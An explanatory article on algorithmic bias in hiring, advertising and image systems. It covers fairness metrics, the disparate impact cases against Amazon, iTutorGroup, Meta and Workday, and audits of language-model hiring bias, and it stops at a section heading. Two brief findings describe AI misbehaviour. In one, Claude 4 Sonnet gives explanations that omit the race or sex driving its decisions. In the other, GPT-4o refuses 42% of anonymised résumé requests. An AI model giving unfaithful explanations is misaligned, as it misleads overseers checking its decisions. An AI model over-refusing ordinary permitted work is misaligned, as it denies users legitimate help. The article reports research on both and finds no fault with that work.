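# Algorithmic bias in recruitment, facial recognition and content moderation, and the dispute over how to measure fairness

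## What does it mean to call an algorithm biased?

An algorithm is biased when it systematically treats one group of people worse than another without a good reason. Much of the research on algorithmic bias concerns software that ranks job applicants, compares a face from a security camera with stored photographs, or finds hateful posts so that a social media company can remove them. The groups are mostly protected groups, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on a trait their members share, such as race or sex.

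Researchers use "bias" in more than one sense. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) defines it as a systematic error in judgement, which presupposes a correct answer to compare with. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses it for any unintended or potentially harmful property of data, and in that sense even a perfectly accurate system can be biased. Its example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women headed 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Search results with the same proportion of women would be accurate but might still reinforce the idea that executives are men. Measurement cannot settle whether that counts as bias, because the answer depends on what people want an image search to do.

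### From examples to a yes or a no

Most of these systems rely on machine learning. Their developers collect past examples instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a good applicant. Each example consists of features, the known details of the case, and a label, the recorded answer. For a hiring tool, the features might be the degrees, past jobs and wording on an application, and the label might be a manager's later rating of that person. A training procedure adjusts the weight of each feature until the program's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the program on examples they held back from training.

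Someone has to choose the label, which is the outcome a hiring program is trained to predict. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law that an employer must first turn a vague wish for "good" employees into a question about something measurable. There are many ways to do this, and some disadvantage protected groups more than others. A program trained to predict length of service will rank applicants differently from one trained to predict sales.

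The output is usually a score. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the program multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the right answer is yes. A face-matching program instead scores how similar two images are. To get a decision, the operator sets a threshold, and every score above it becomes a yes, or positive prediction.

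The textbook chapter *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a common threshold for probabilities. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, and course notes from Carnegie Mellon University include this in the choice of threshold. Suppose a wrong yes does harm *a* and a wrong no does harm *b*. For a person whose probability of being a true yes is *p*, answering yes has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and answering no has an expected harm of *pb*. Yes has the lower expected harm when *p* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). An employer who thinks it three times as bad to miss a good applicant as to interview a poor one should set the threshold at 0.25. This threshold reflects the employer's view of the harms, and applicants might weigh them differently.

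### The four outcomes

A yes-or-no decision can be right or wrong either way, so it has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented group of 1,000 job applicants, 300 of whom would do the job well.

| | Would do the job well | Would not do it well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's answer is yes (shortlist) | 180 true positives | 70 false positives | 250 |
| System's answer is no (reject) | 120 false negatives | 630 true negatives | 750 |
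| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of the group for whom the predicted thing is true: 300 of 1,000, or 30%.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of suitable applicants who get a yes: 180 of 300, or 60%. The remaining 40% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants who get a yes: 70 of 700, or 10%.
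- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of yeses that are correct: 180 of 250, or 72%.
- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that gets a yes: 250 of 1,000, or 25%.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 70 unsuitable applicants shortlisted by mistake. They make up 10% of all unsuitable applicants but 28% of the shortlist.

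Moving the threshold changes most of these figures at once. Suppose the employer lowers it and the shortlist now contains 240 suitable and 140 unsuitable people. The true positive rate rises to 80%, but the false positive rate doubles to 20%, and only 63% of the shortlist is suitable. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer yeses, fewer false positives and more false negatives, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto explain. The base rate stays at 30% because it describes the applicants, not the software.

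"Positive" refers only to the system's answer. A yes helps a job applicant, but it can harm a person whose face the software matches to a suspect's, or a user whose post it classifies as hateful. A false positive in hiring therefore benefits the applicant, while in a police search it can put an innocent person under suspicion. In hiring, the people with a grievance are the false negatives, the suitable applicants whom the system rejects.

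It is often difficult to fill in such a table for a real system. An employer knows whom it shortlisted, so anyone with its records can calculate the selection rate. But it seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed, and nobody can calculate the true or false positive rate without knowing that. Rates for small groups are also unstable. If a group had only six suitable applicants, a different decision about one of them would change its true positive rate by 17 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard audits frequently report violations in small groups that are essentially noise, and also miss real disparities in larger ones.

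### Where disparities come from

Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. The problem shrinks when she collects more pictures of women, because the detector had been trained on too few. Her colleague trains a program on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it seldom rates women as suitable. He collects more examples of women too, but nothing changes, because the people who supplied the ratings had marked women down and the new ratings had the same bias.

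Image collections often have the smile detector's problem of unrepresentative examples. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite research showing that a program trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. Even when a sample matches the population, a program trained on it can work badly for a small minority. A group that makes up 5% of the population supplies 5% of the examples, so learning patterns that matter only for that group does little to reduce the total error the program is designed to minimise.

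Labels that record past prejudice are harder to detect. Barocas and Selbst explain that if an employer has consistently turned down graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a program trained on those decisions can learn to do the same. Ordinary testing will not reveal this because the test examples carry the same biased labels. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that such a model would seem to perform well. A subtler version of the problem arises when developers use a label to represent something nobody recorded, such as using arrests to represent crime. With enough data, random errors in such a label average out, but errors that are more frequent for one group do not. For example, police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily will record more arrests there for the same amount of crime.

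Deleting race and sex from the data may not remove bias, because other features can act as proxies for them. Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. But American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance can also indicate race, and the company dropped it. Removing gendered terms from Amazon's recruiting tool did not solve the problem because the model used other proxies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Proxies are hard to handle because they can also carry real information about the job. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track race before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before an employer may keep it anyway.

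The threshold can create or widen a disparity after training has finished. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another score above 60 points, while 20% and 10% score above 70. With a threshold of 60, members of the second group are three-quarters as likely to get a yes as members of the first. With a threshold of 70, they are half as likely, although nobody's score has changed.

### Copying a bias and making it worse

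A system that learns from people may copy their bias. According to Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a program at St George's Hospital reproduced staff evaluations of medical-school applicants with 90% to 95% fidelity, including the racism and sexism in them. A system may also amplify bias, producing a larger gap between groups than the human judgements or other data it learned from. To tell copying from amplification, a researcher has to compare the gap in the system's output with the gap in its training data, or with the gap that people produce on the same task.

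*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared the output of a program that describes who is doing what in photographs with the data used to train it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures that showed cooking, but the program named a man as the cook in only 16% of new ones. Across all the activities studied, gender imbalances grew by an average of 5 percentage points.

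Part of such an effect can come from the threshold. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the same team's predictions for a second image collection, in which the average amplification was 4 points. The program had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the threshold so that the shares matched, the measured amplification fell to 0.1 points, compared with 2.1 under the correction method Zhao and colleagues had designed. According to *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), zero amplification means only that the model adds nothing to the bias already in the data, not that the system is unbiased.

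Glickman and Sharot compared people and software that learned from the same judgements, in a task where the right answer was known. They showed 50 volunteers arrays of 12 faces and asked whether each array looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but the volunteers chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. A second group of people, who saw the first group's answers before judging new arrays, chose it 55% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the first group's rate.

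The researchers traced the program's extra bias to inconsistency in the volunteers' answers. When they trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If the pictures don't help predict the labels, a program makes the fewest mistakes by always guessing the more common label, which turns a split of 53 to 47 into 100 to 0. Amplification is therefore a real possibility wherever human judgements are erratic, as ratings of job candidates may well be. The program's bias also influenced another group of volunteers, who saw its answer after giving their own and went from choosing "more sad" 50% of the time to 56%.

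Some researchers think the same thing happens in large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that the models' biases are typically larger than those in the training data or in people, and that cleaner data alone is therefore unlikely to remove them. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, models that judged people's competence from their faces showed a larger bias than human participants did. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this comparison, which is that the instructions told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, and the effect might be different without those instructions.

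### Two legal ideas of discrimination

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and both appear throughout the debate about algorithms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. To prove it, a worker has to show that the employer discriminated intentionally (UNC School of Government, *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration*, 2025). The concept fits a manager who tells a program to reject women, but it fits poorly when the disparity comes from old labels or proxies that nobody chose in order to discriminate. Barocas and Selbst consider this the usual situation in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014).

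Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for its better jobs, without having studied whether either was related to job performance. In North Carolina, where the plant was located, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination, also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

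The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the statute's three steps for a disparate-impact case. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Barocas and Selbst expect this test to work better against inaccurate models than accurate ones. If a model predicts job performance, an employer can probably justify it, even when its predictions rest on proxies or reflect other people's discrimination.

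The two ideas can also conflict. An employer must ignore the protected trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact, which Cofone calls a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel raised a constitutional objection on similar grounds, arguing that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. It argued that disparate impact should cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. On that view, selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII and that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law.

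## Have hiring systems in real use discriminated?

Some have, but the evidence is much stronger in some cases than in others. Amazon's own staff found that an experimental résumé scorer marked women down. A tutoring company paid to settle a US regulator's claim that its software rejected older applicants. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France decided that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements discriminates by sex. In the largest case, a lawsuit against the software company Workday, no court has yet ruled on whether the company's tools discriminate.

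### Amazon's résumé scorer

In 2014 Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Reuters revealed the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), citing five unnamed people who knew of it. The developers trained the software on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

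Amazon's software penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but they could still have sorted applicants by sex in other ways. The team had built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and each recognised about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as programming languages. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", which are harder for an engineer to recognise as gendered than "women's".

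The source of the bias is uncertain because Amazon has not published what outcome the models learned to predict. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* describes the training material as a decade of hiring data, which would mean that the models copied Amazon's past choices. Reuters described it only as résumés submitted to the company. If the models favoured people who resembled earlier applicants, they could have penalised women even if Amazon's recruiters had always judged women fairly.

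It is also unclear whether the tool led Amazon to turn women away. Reuters' sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Nobody outside the company knows how large the gap in ratings was. The models also often recommended unqualified people, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The case is still good evidence that a hiring model can learn a bias nobody intended.

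### A written rule at iTutorGroup

In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job-discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup for age discrimination. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that more than 200 qualified applicants were rejected as a result. One woman noticed when she reapplied with a later date of birth, changed nothing else, and was offered an interview. The case is often called an AI discrimination case, although it did not involve a learned bias.

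The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. It denied wrongdoing, and because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

If the EEOC was right, someone chose the two age limits and wrote them into the software. That would be a clear case of disparate treatment, and anyone who could read the program would find it. Amazon's models contained no comparable instruction to reject women. Their bias was in the weights attached to thousands of words, and the company had to examine the ratings to discover it.

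### Job advertisements that reach mostly men or mostly women

Software can also influence hiring before anyone applies, by deciding who hears about a job. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults in a city, but usually pays to reach only part of it, and the platform selects which part. Each time the platform can show a user an advertisement, it runs an automatic auction among advertisers. The winner depends on the bids and on the platform's estimate of how likely the user is to respond. If the software predicts that men will click on an advertisement for lumberjack jobs more often than women will, men will see it more often, even if the advertiser asked to reach both.

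For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for real jobs and gave them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the advertisements were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. Facebook did not report users' race, so the researchers built their audiences from voter records and inferred race from where the viewers lived.

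In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the source of the skew by making the pictures in some advertisements almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery was still skewed according to whether the hidden picture was stereotypically male or female. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been predicting their interest from the images.

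Advertising prices can also produce a gap between men and women. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, targeting men and women equally. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click on it. Other advertisers were paying more to reach women, so a system that looked for the cheapest views showed the advertisement to more men.

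Some of these gaps may arise because more men than women are qualified for the advertised job. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) controlled for this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by pairing jobs with similar requirements but different existing workforces. One pair was delivery drivers for Domino's, who are mostly men, and for the grocery service Instacart, who are more often women. Facebook delivered the paired advertisements to different proportions of men and women, but the researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. Qualifications therefore cannot explain the whole gap on Facebook, and LinkedIn's result suggests that a large platform can avoid it.

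The campaign group Global Witness tested job advertising on Facebook in Britain in 2021. Men made up 96% of the people who saw its advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw the one for nursery nurses. Similar tests in other countries led women's rights groups to complain about Meta, Facebook's owner, to the Dutch and French equality bodies.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's system discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The Institute found that Meta had not justified the difference and needed to change its system. France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion in October 2025 and recommended that Meta correct how it distributes job advertisements. Meta disagreed with the French decision. Neither body can force Meta to comply, but their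 findings are stronger evidence than a lawsuit's allegations because both bodies examined a system in everyday use and heard from the company before deciding.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to post jobs and to collect and sort applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and that every one rejected him. Some rejections arrived within hours, according to a 2026 article from Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, which summarizes Reuters reporting. Others came in the middle of the night, HR Dive reported, and Mobley inferred that a machine had sent them. His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race.

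The plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an average applicant would get seven or eight offers from 100 applications, so Mobley's record is unusual. But it doesn't show why he was rejected, because strong competition, a poor match with the jobs or prejudice among recruiters could have had the same result.

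#### Can a software vendor be responsible?

Mobley first had to overcome the objection that Workday had never been in a position to employ him. The court dismissed his original complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to Proskauer's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). In July, Judge Rita Lin ruled on the amended complaint and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it recruited candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she accepted that Workday could be an agent of the employers, meaning a company to which they had delegated part of their own work.

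The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats Lin's earlier reasoning. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday's tools, and that the tools took part in the decision by recommending some people over others. A vendor whose product merely carried out the employer's instructions would not be liable. Lin gave the example of a spreadsheet maker, which would not be responsible if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the oldest. As Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes, she also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, which left disparate impact.

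This theory matters for other vendors too, because if only employers were liable, applicants would have to sue each of them separately over what might be a single flaw in a shared product. However, Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, were enough for the claim to proceed. Whether Workday acted as the employers' agent is still in dispute.

#### Who may join the case

On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action, a lawsuit that people in a similar position can choose to join. It covers only the age claim, under a federal law that protects workers aged 40 and over. To join, a person must have applied through Workday since September 2020, and Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending them. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills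 Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting, could be enough.

Workday objected that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave its possible victims uninformed. At this stage she applied a test close to plausibility and did not weigh the competing evidence. Approval's only direct effect was to let the plaintiffs notify others. KEYT reported that Workday called it a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that relied on allegations. That is accurate, though news coverage sometimes treated the approval as a sign that the plaintiffs were winning on the facts.

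#### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Lin wrote that Workday's submissions strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The court noted in its *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the lawyers had not demanded documents from any of Workday's customers, although they had received a customer list in October 2025.

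Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagreed on 6 March. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the order changed little, but a ruling for Workday would have removed the basis of the collective action. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal against the order immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

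On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's own discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its Californian headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday can be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers are liable for theirs. Lin also let another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, pursue a disability claim, which alleges that the tools can infer poor health from proxies such as medical leave.

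Two other claims failed because the plaintiffs had added them without the court's permission. One plaintiff alleged discrimination against her as an Asian American, and the group alleged that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own staff.

#### Workday's defence and the next hearing

The plaintiffs asked on 14 September 2026 to expand the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those people, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to the company. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings.

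Workday's broader defence is that employers decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight, which rates applications, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, a finding about one employer's version may be weak evidence about another's, which is a serious obstacle to trying all the claims together.

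Workday also told Fortune (2025) that its AI looks only at qualifications and is not "trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This is a better defence against a claim of direct discrimination than against one of disparate impact, which can arise through proxies for those characteristics. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes the allegation.

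Workday points out that the plaintiffs, in their declarations, reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a string of rejections weaker evidence that the software is biased. It does not rule out a disparate impact, which legally depends on whether the features lower a whole group's chances. Because the plaintiffs nearly always failed, comparing their results cannot reveal a difference in success rates.

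Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will then have to decide whether the applicants can sue together, not whether the tools discriminate. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still bring individual claims.

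Reports often mention *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alongside Mobley's case. But the Eightfold case is about whether the company properly disclosed the profiles and scores it generated about applicants, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### Why outsiders can rarely test hiring software

To measure whether a screening tool has a disparate impact, a researcher needs many applicants' scores and their age, race or sex, along with the employers' decisions. Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney–client privilege protected the data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to *California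 Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not oblige Workday to reveal them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, who work for a law firm, advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing so that it stays privileged too.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the company had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Yet some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, since Workday hires with the same tools. Those reports may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but they cannot replace records from the thousands of employers that use the software.

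Sending matched applications, as the iTutorGroup applicant did, only partly overcomes the secrecy. Her test worked because a fixed rule depended on a single fact. With a learned model, a researcher would need many pairs to distinguish a small bias from chance, and would see only the employer's reply. An applicant usually can't tell whether the employer had switched on the AI, what score it gave, or whether a recruiter ignored the score. Public audits could supply some of the missing figures, and New York City requires them for certain hiring tools.

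Facebook's advertising was easier to study because anyone could buy an advertisement and see its audience broken down by sex. Researchers can also test many large language models directly, giving them thousands of invented résumés without an employer's permission. These experiments can measure a model's preferences precisely, but they cannot show how an employer has configured it or what recruiters do with its answers.

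## Do language models favour some job applicants over others?

Many language models favour some applicants over others, but usually by small margins, and the favoured group differs between experiments. In one comparison of 14 models, the only one from 2023 favoured white and male names, while later models mostly favoured Black and female names or showed no gap. Other experiments found differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, higher salary estimates for men, or no reliable effect of the name. Nearly all of these experiments adapt a method that social scientists first used to study human employers.

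### Changing only the name

An employer that interviews few Black applicants may be discriminating, or it may be responding to differences in experience that a researcher can't see. A correspondence audit can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers send employers invented applications and assign the names at random, so the same résumé sometimes carries a name common among white people and sometimes one common among Black people. Any consistent difference in the replies must come from the name.

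Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They chose distinctively white and Black names from birth certificates and dropped any that people in a street survey did not associate with the expected race. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but by only 0.5 points for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

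In a larger audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters found a smaller gap. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, which contacted 24% of the applicants. Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well overall because discrimination against men at some companies offset discrimination against women at others.

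Names are an imperfect signal of race because some employers may not notice them and a name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan also measured only callbacks, not job offers or pay. Audits of language models have the same weaknesses, and they measure a program's answer to an invented request rather than an employer's decision about a real vacancy. But they are cheap enough to repeat tens of thousands of times.

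### The reversal after 2023

Some early audits tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that three such models favoured female names in 11.1% of cases. More recent experiments mostly ask a model in plain English whether to interview someone.

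Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The profiles in each pair differed only in the candidate's name. They gave each model one profile at a time and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview.

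Most pairs received the same answer twice, so the result depends on the pairs that did not. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model from 2023, only the white name got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. If names had no effect, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even division:

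(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

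Gao and colleagues suggest that the cause is alignment, the further training in which developers teach a model how to behave after it has learned from a large body of text. They think the models learned from the original text to prefer white men, and that alignment first overcorrected this preference and then became more accurate. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment compared finished models and did not vary their training. Model size may also matter, since the 3.01-point gap came from a small version of Meta's Llama, while a larger version released four months later had a gap of only 0.16 points, which could be due to chance.

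The bigger weakness in Gao and colleagues' study is that GPT-3.5 alone represents all models from before 2024. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models from roughly that period, including GPT-3.5. Across all seven, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé. Gao and colleagues have good evidence that GPT-3.5 differs from its successors on their particular question, but not that older models in general favoured men.

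### What a company description can change

Real hiring requests contain more than a profile and a job title. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models simple requests and told them not to discriminate, and racial gaps in interview rates almost disappeared, as in earlier research. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and kept the instructions against bias.

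With Meta's details in the request, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's phrases praising diversity, which might have explained the direction.

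The racial gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the applicant's race or sex reversed the decision on 63 résumés, and none of the explanations mentioned either trait. An employer that checks a model's explanations for discrimination could therefore miss it.

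Removing names from résumés still leaves proxies for race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group to anonymised résumés, at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. This supports one of the plaintiffs' premises in *Mobley v. Workday*, that software could infer race from a Morehouse degree, although in this study the inference helped the applicant.

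When the name is the only cue to an applicant's gender, removing it reduces bias more than telling the model to ignore it. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Résumés with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was significant in four of the models. Telling the models to disregard name and gender had no meaningful effect, while removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gap. However, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests with the name removed, apparently because the placeholder text triggered its safety filter.

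### Editing the model's internal activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in each of its layers. The list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about white and Black people tend to lie in different parts of that space, the line between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race. The method moves every applicant to the same position along that line:

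1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race of the person described, and calculate the average activations for each group, **r₊** and **r₋**.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that highly variable numbers do not dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the race direction, **u**.
3. Find where each average lies along **u** and take the midpoint, *b* = ½(**r₊**·**u** + **r₋**·**u**).
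4. When the model reads a real application, replace each activation **v** with **v′** = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

Since **u** has length 1, the new position along the race direction is **v′**·**u** = **v**·**u** − (**v**·**u** − *b*) = *b* for every application. If the two group averages are at 2 and 6, *b* is their midpoint, 4. An application at 5 then moves back by 1, and one at 2.5 moves forward by 1.5. Information at right angles to the race direction, which ideally includes the applicant's skills, stays the same. The researchers made the same kind of edit for gender, in every layer and for every piece of text.

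They calculated the directions from invented scenarios and tested the edit on real résumés. It usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point and always to below 2.5, even when an applicant's college was the only sign of their race. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Google's Gemma 3. When applicants were moved to zero along the directions instead of to the midpoint, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

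The edit seems more reliable than written instructions, but it requires access to a model's internal calculations. An employer can get this access if it runs the model itself, but only the developer can edit a commercial model such as GPT-4o or Claude.

### More interviews for women, higher pay for men

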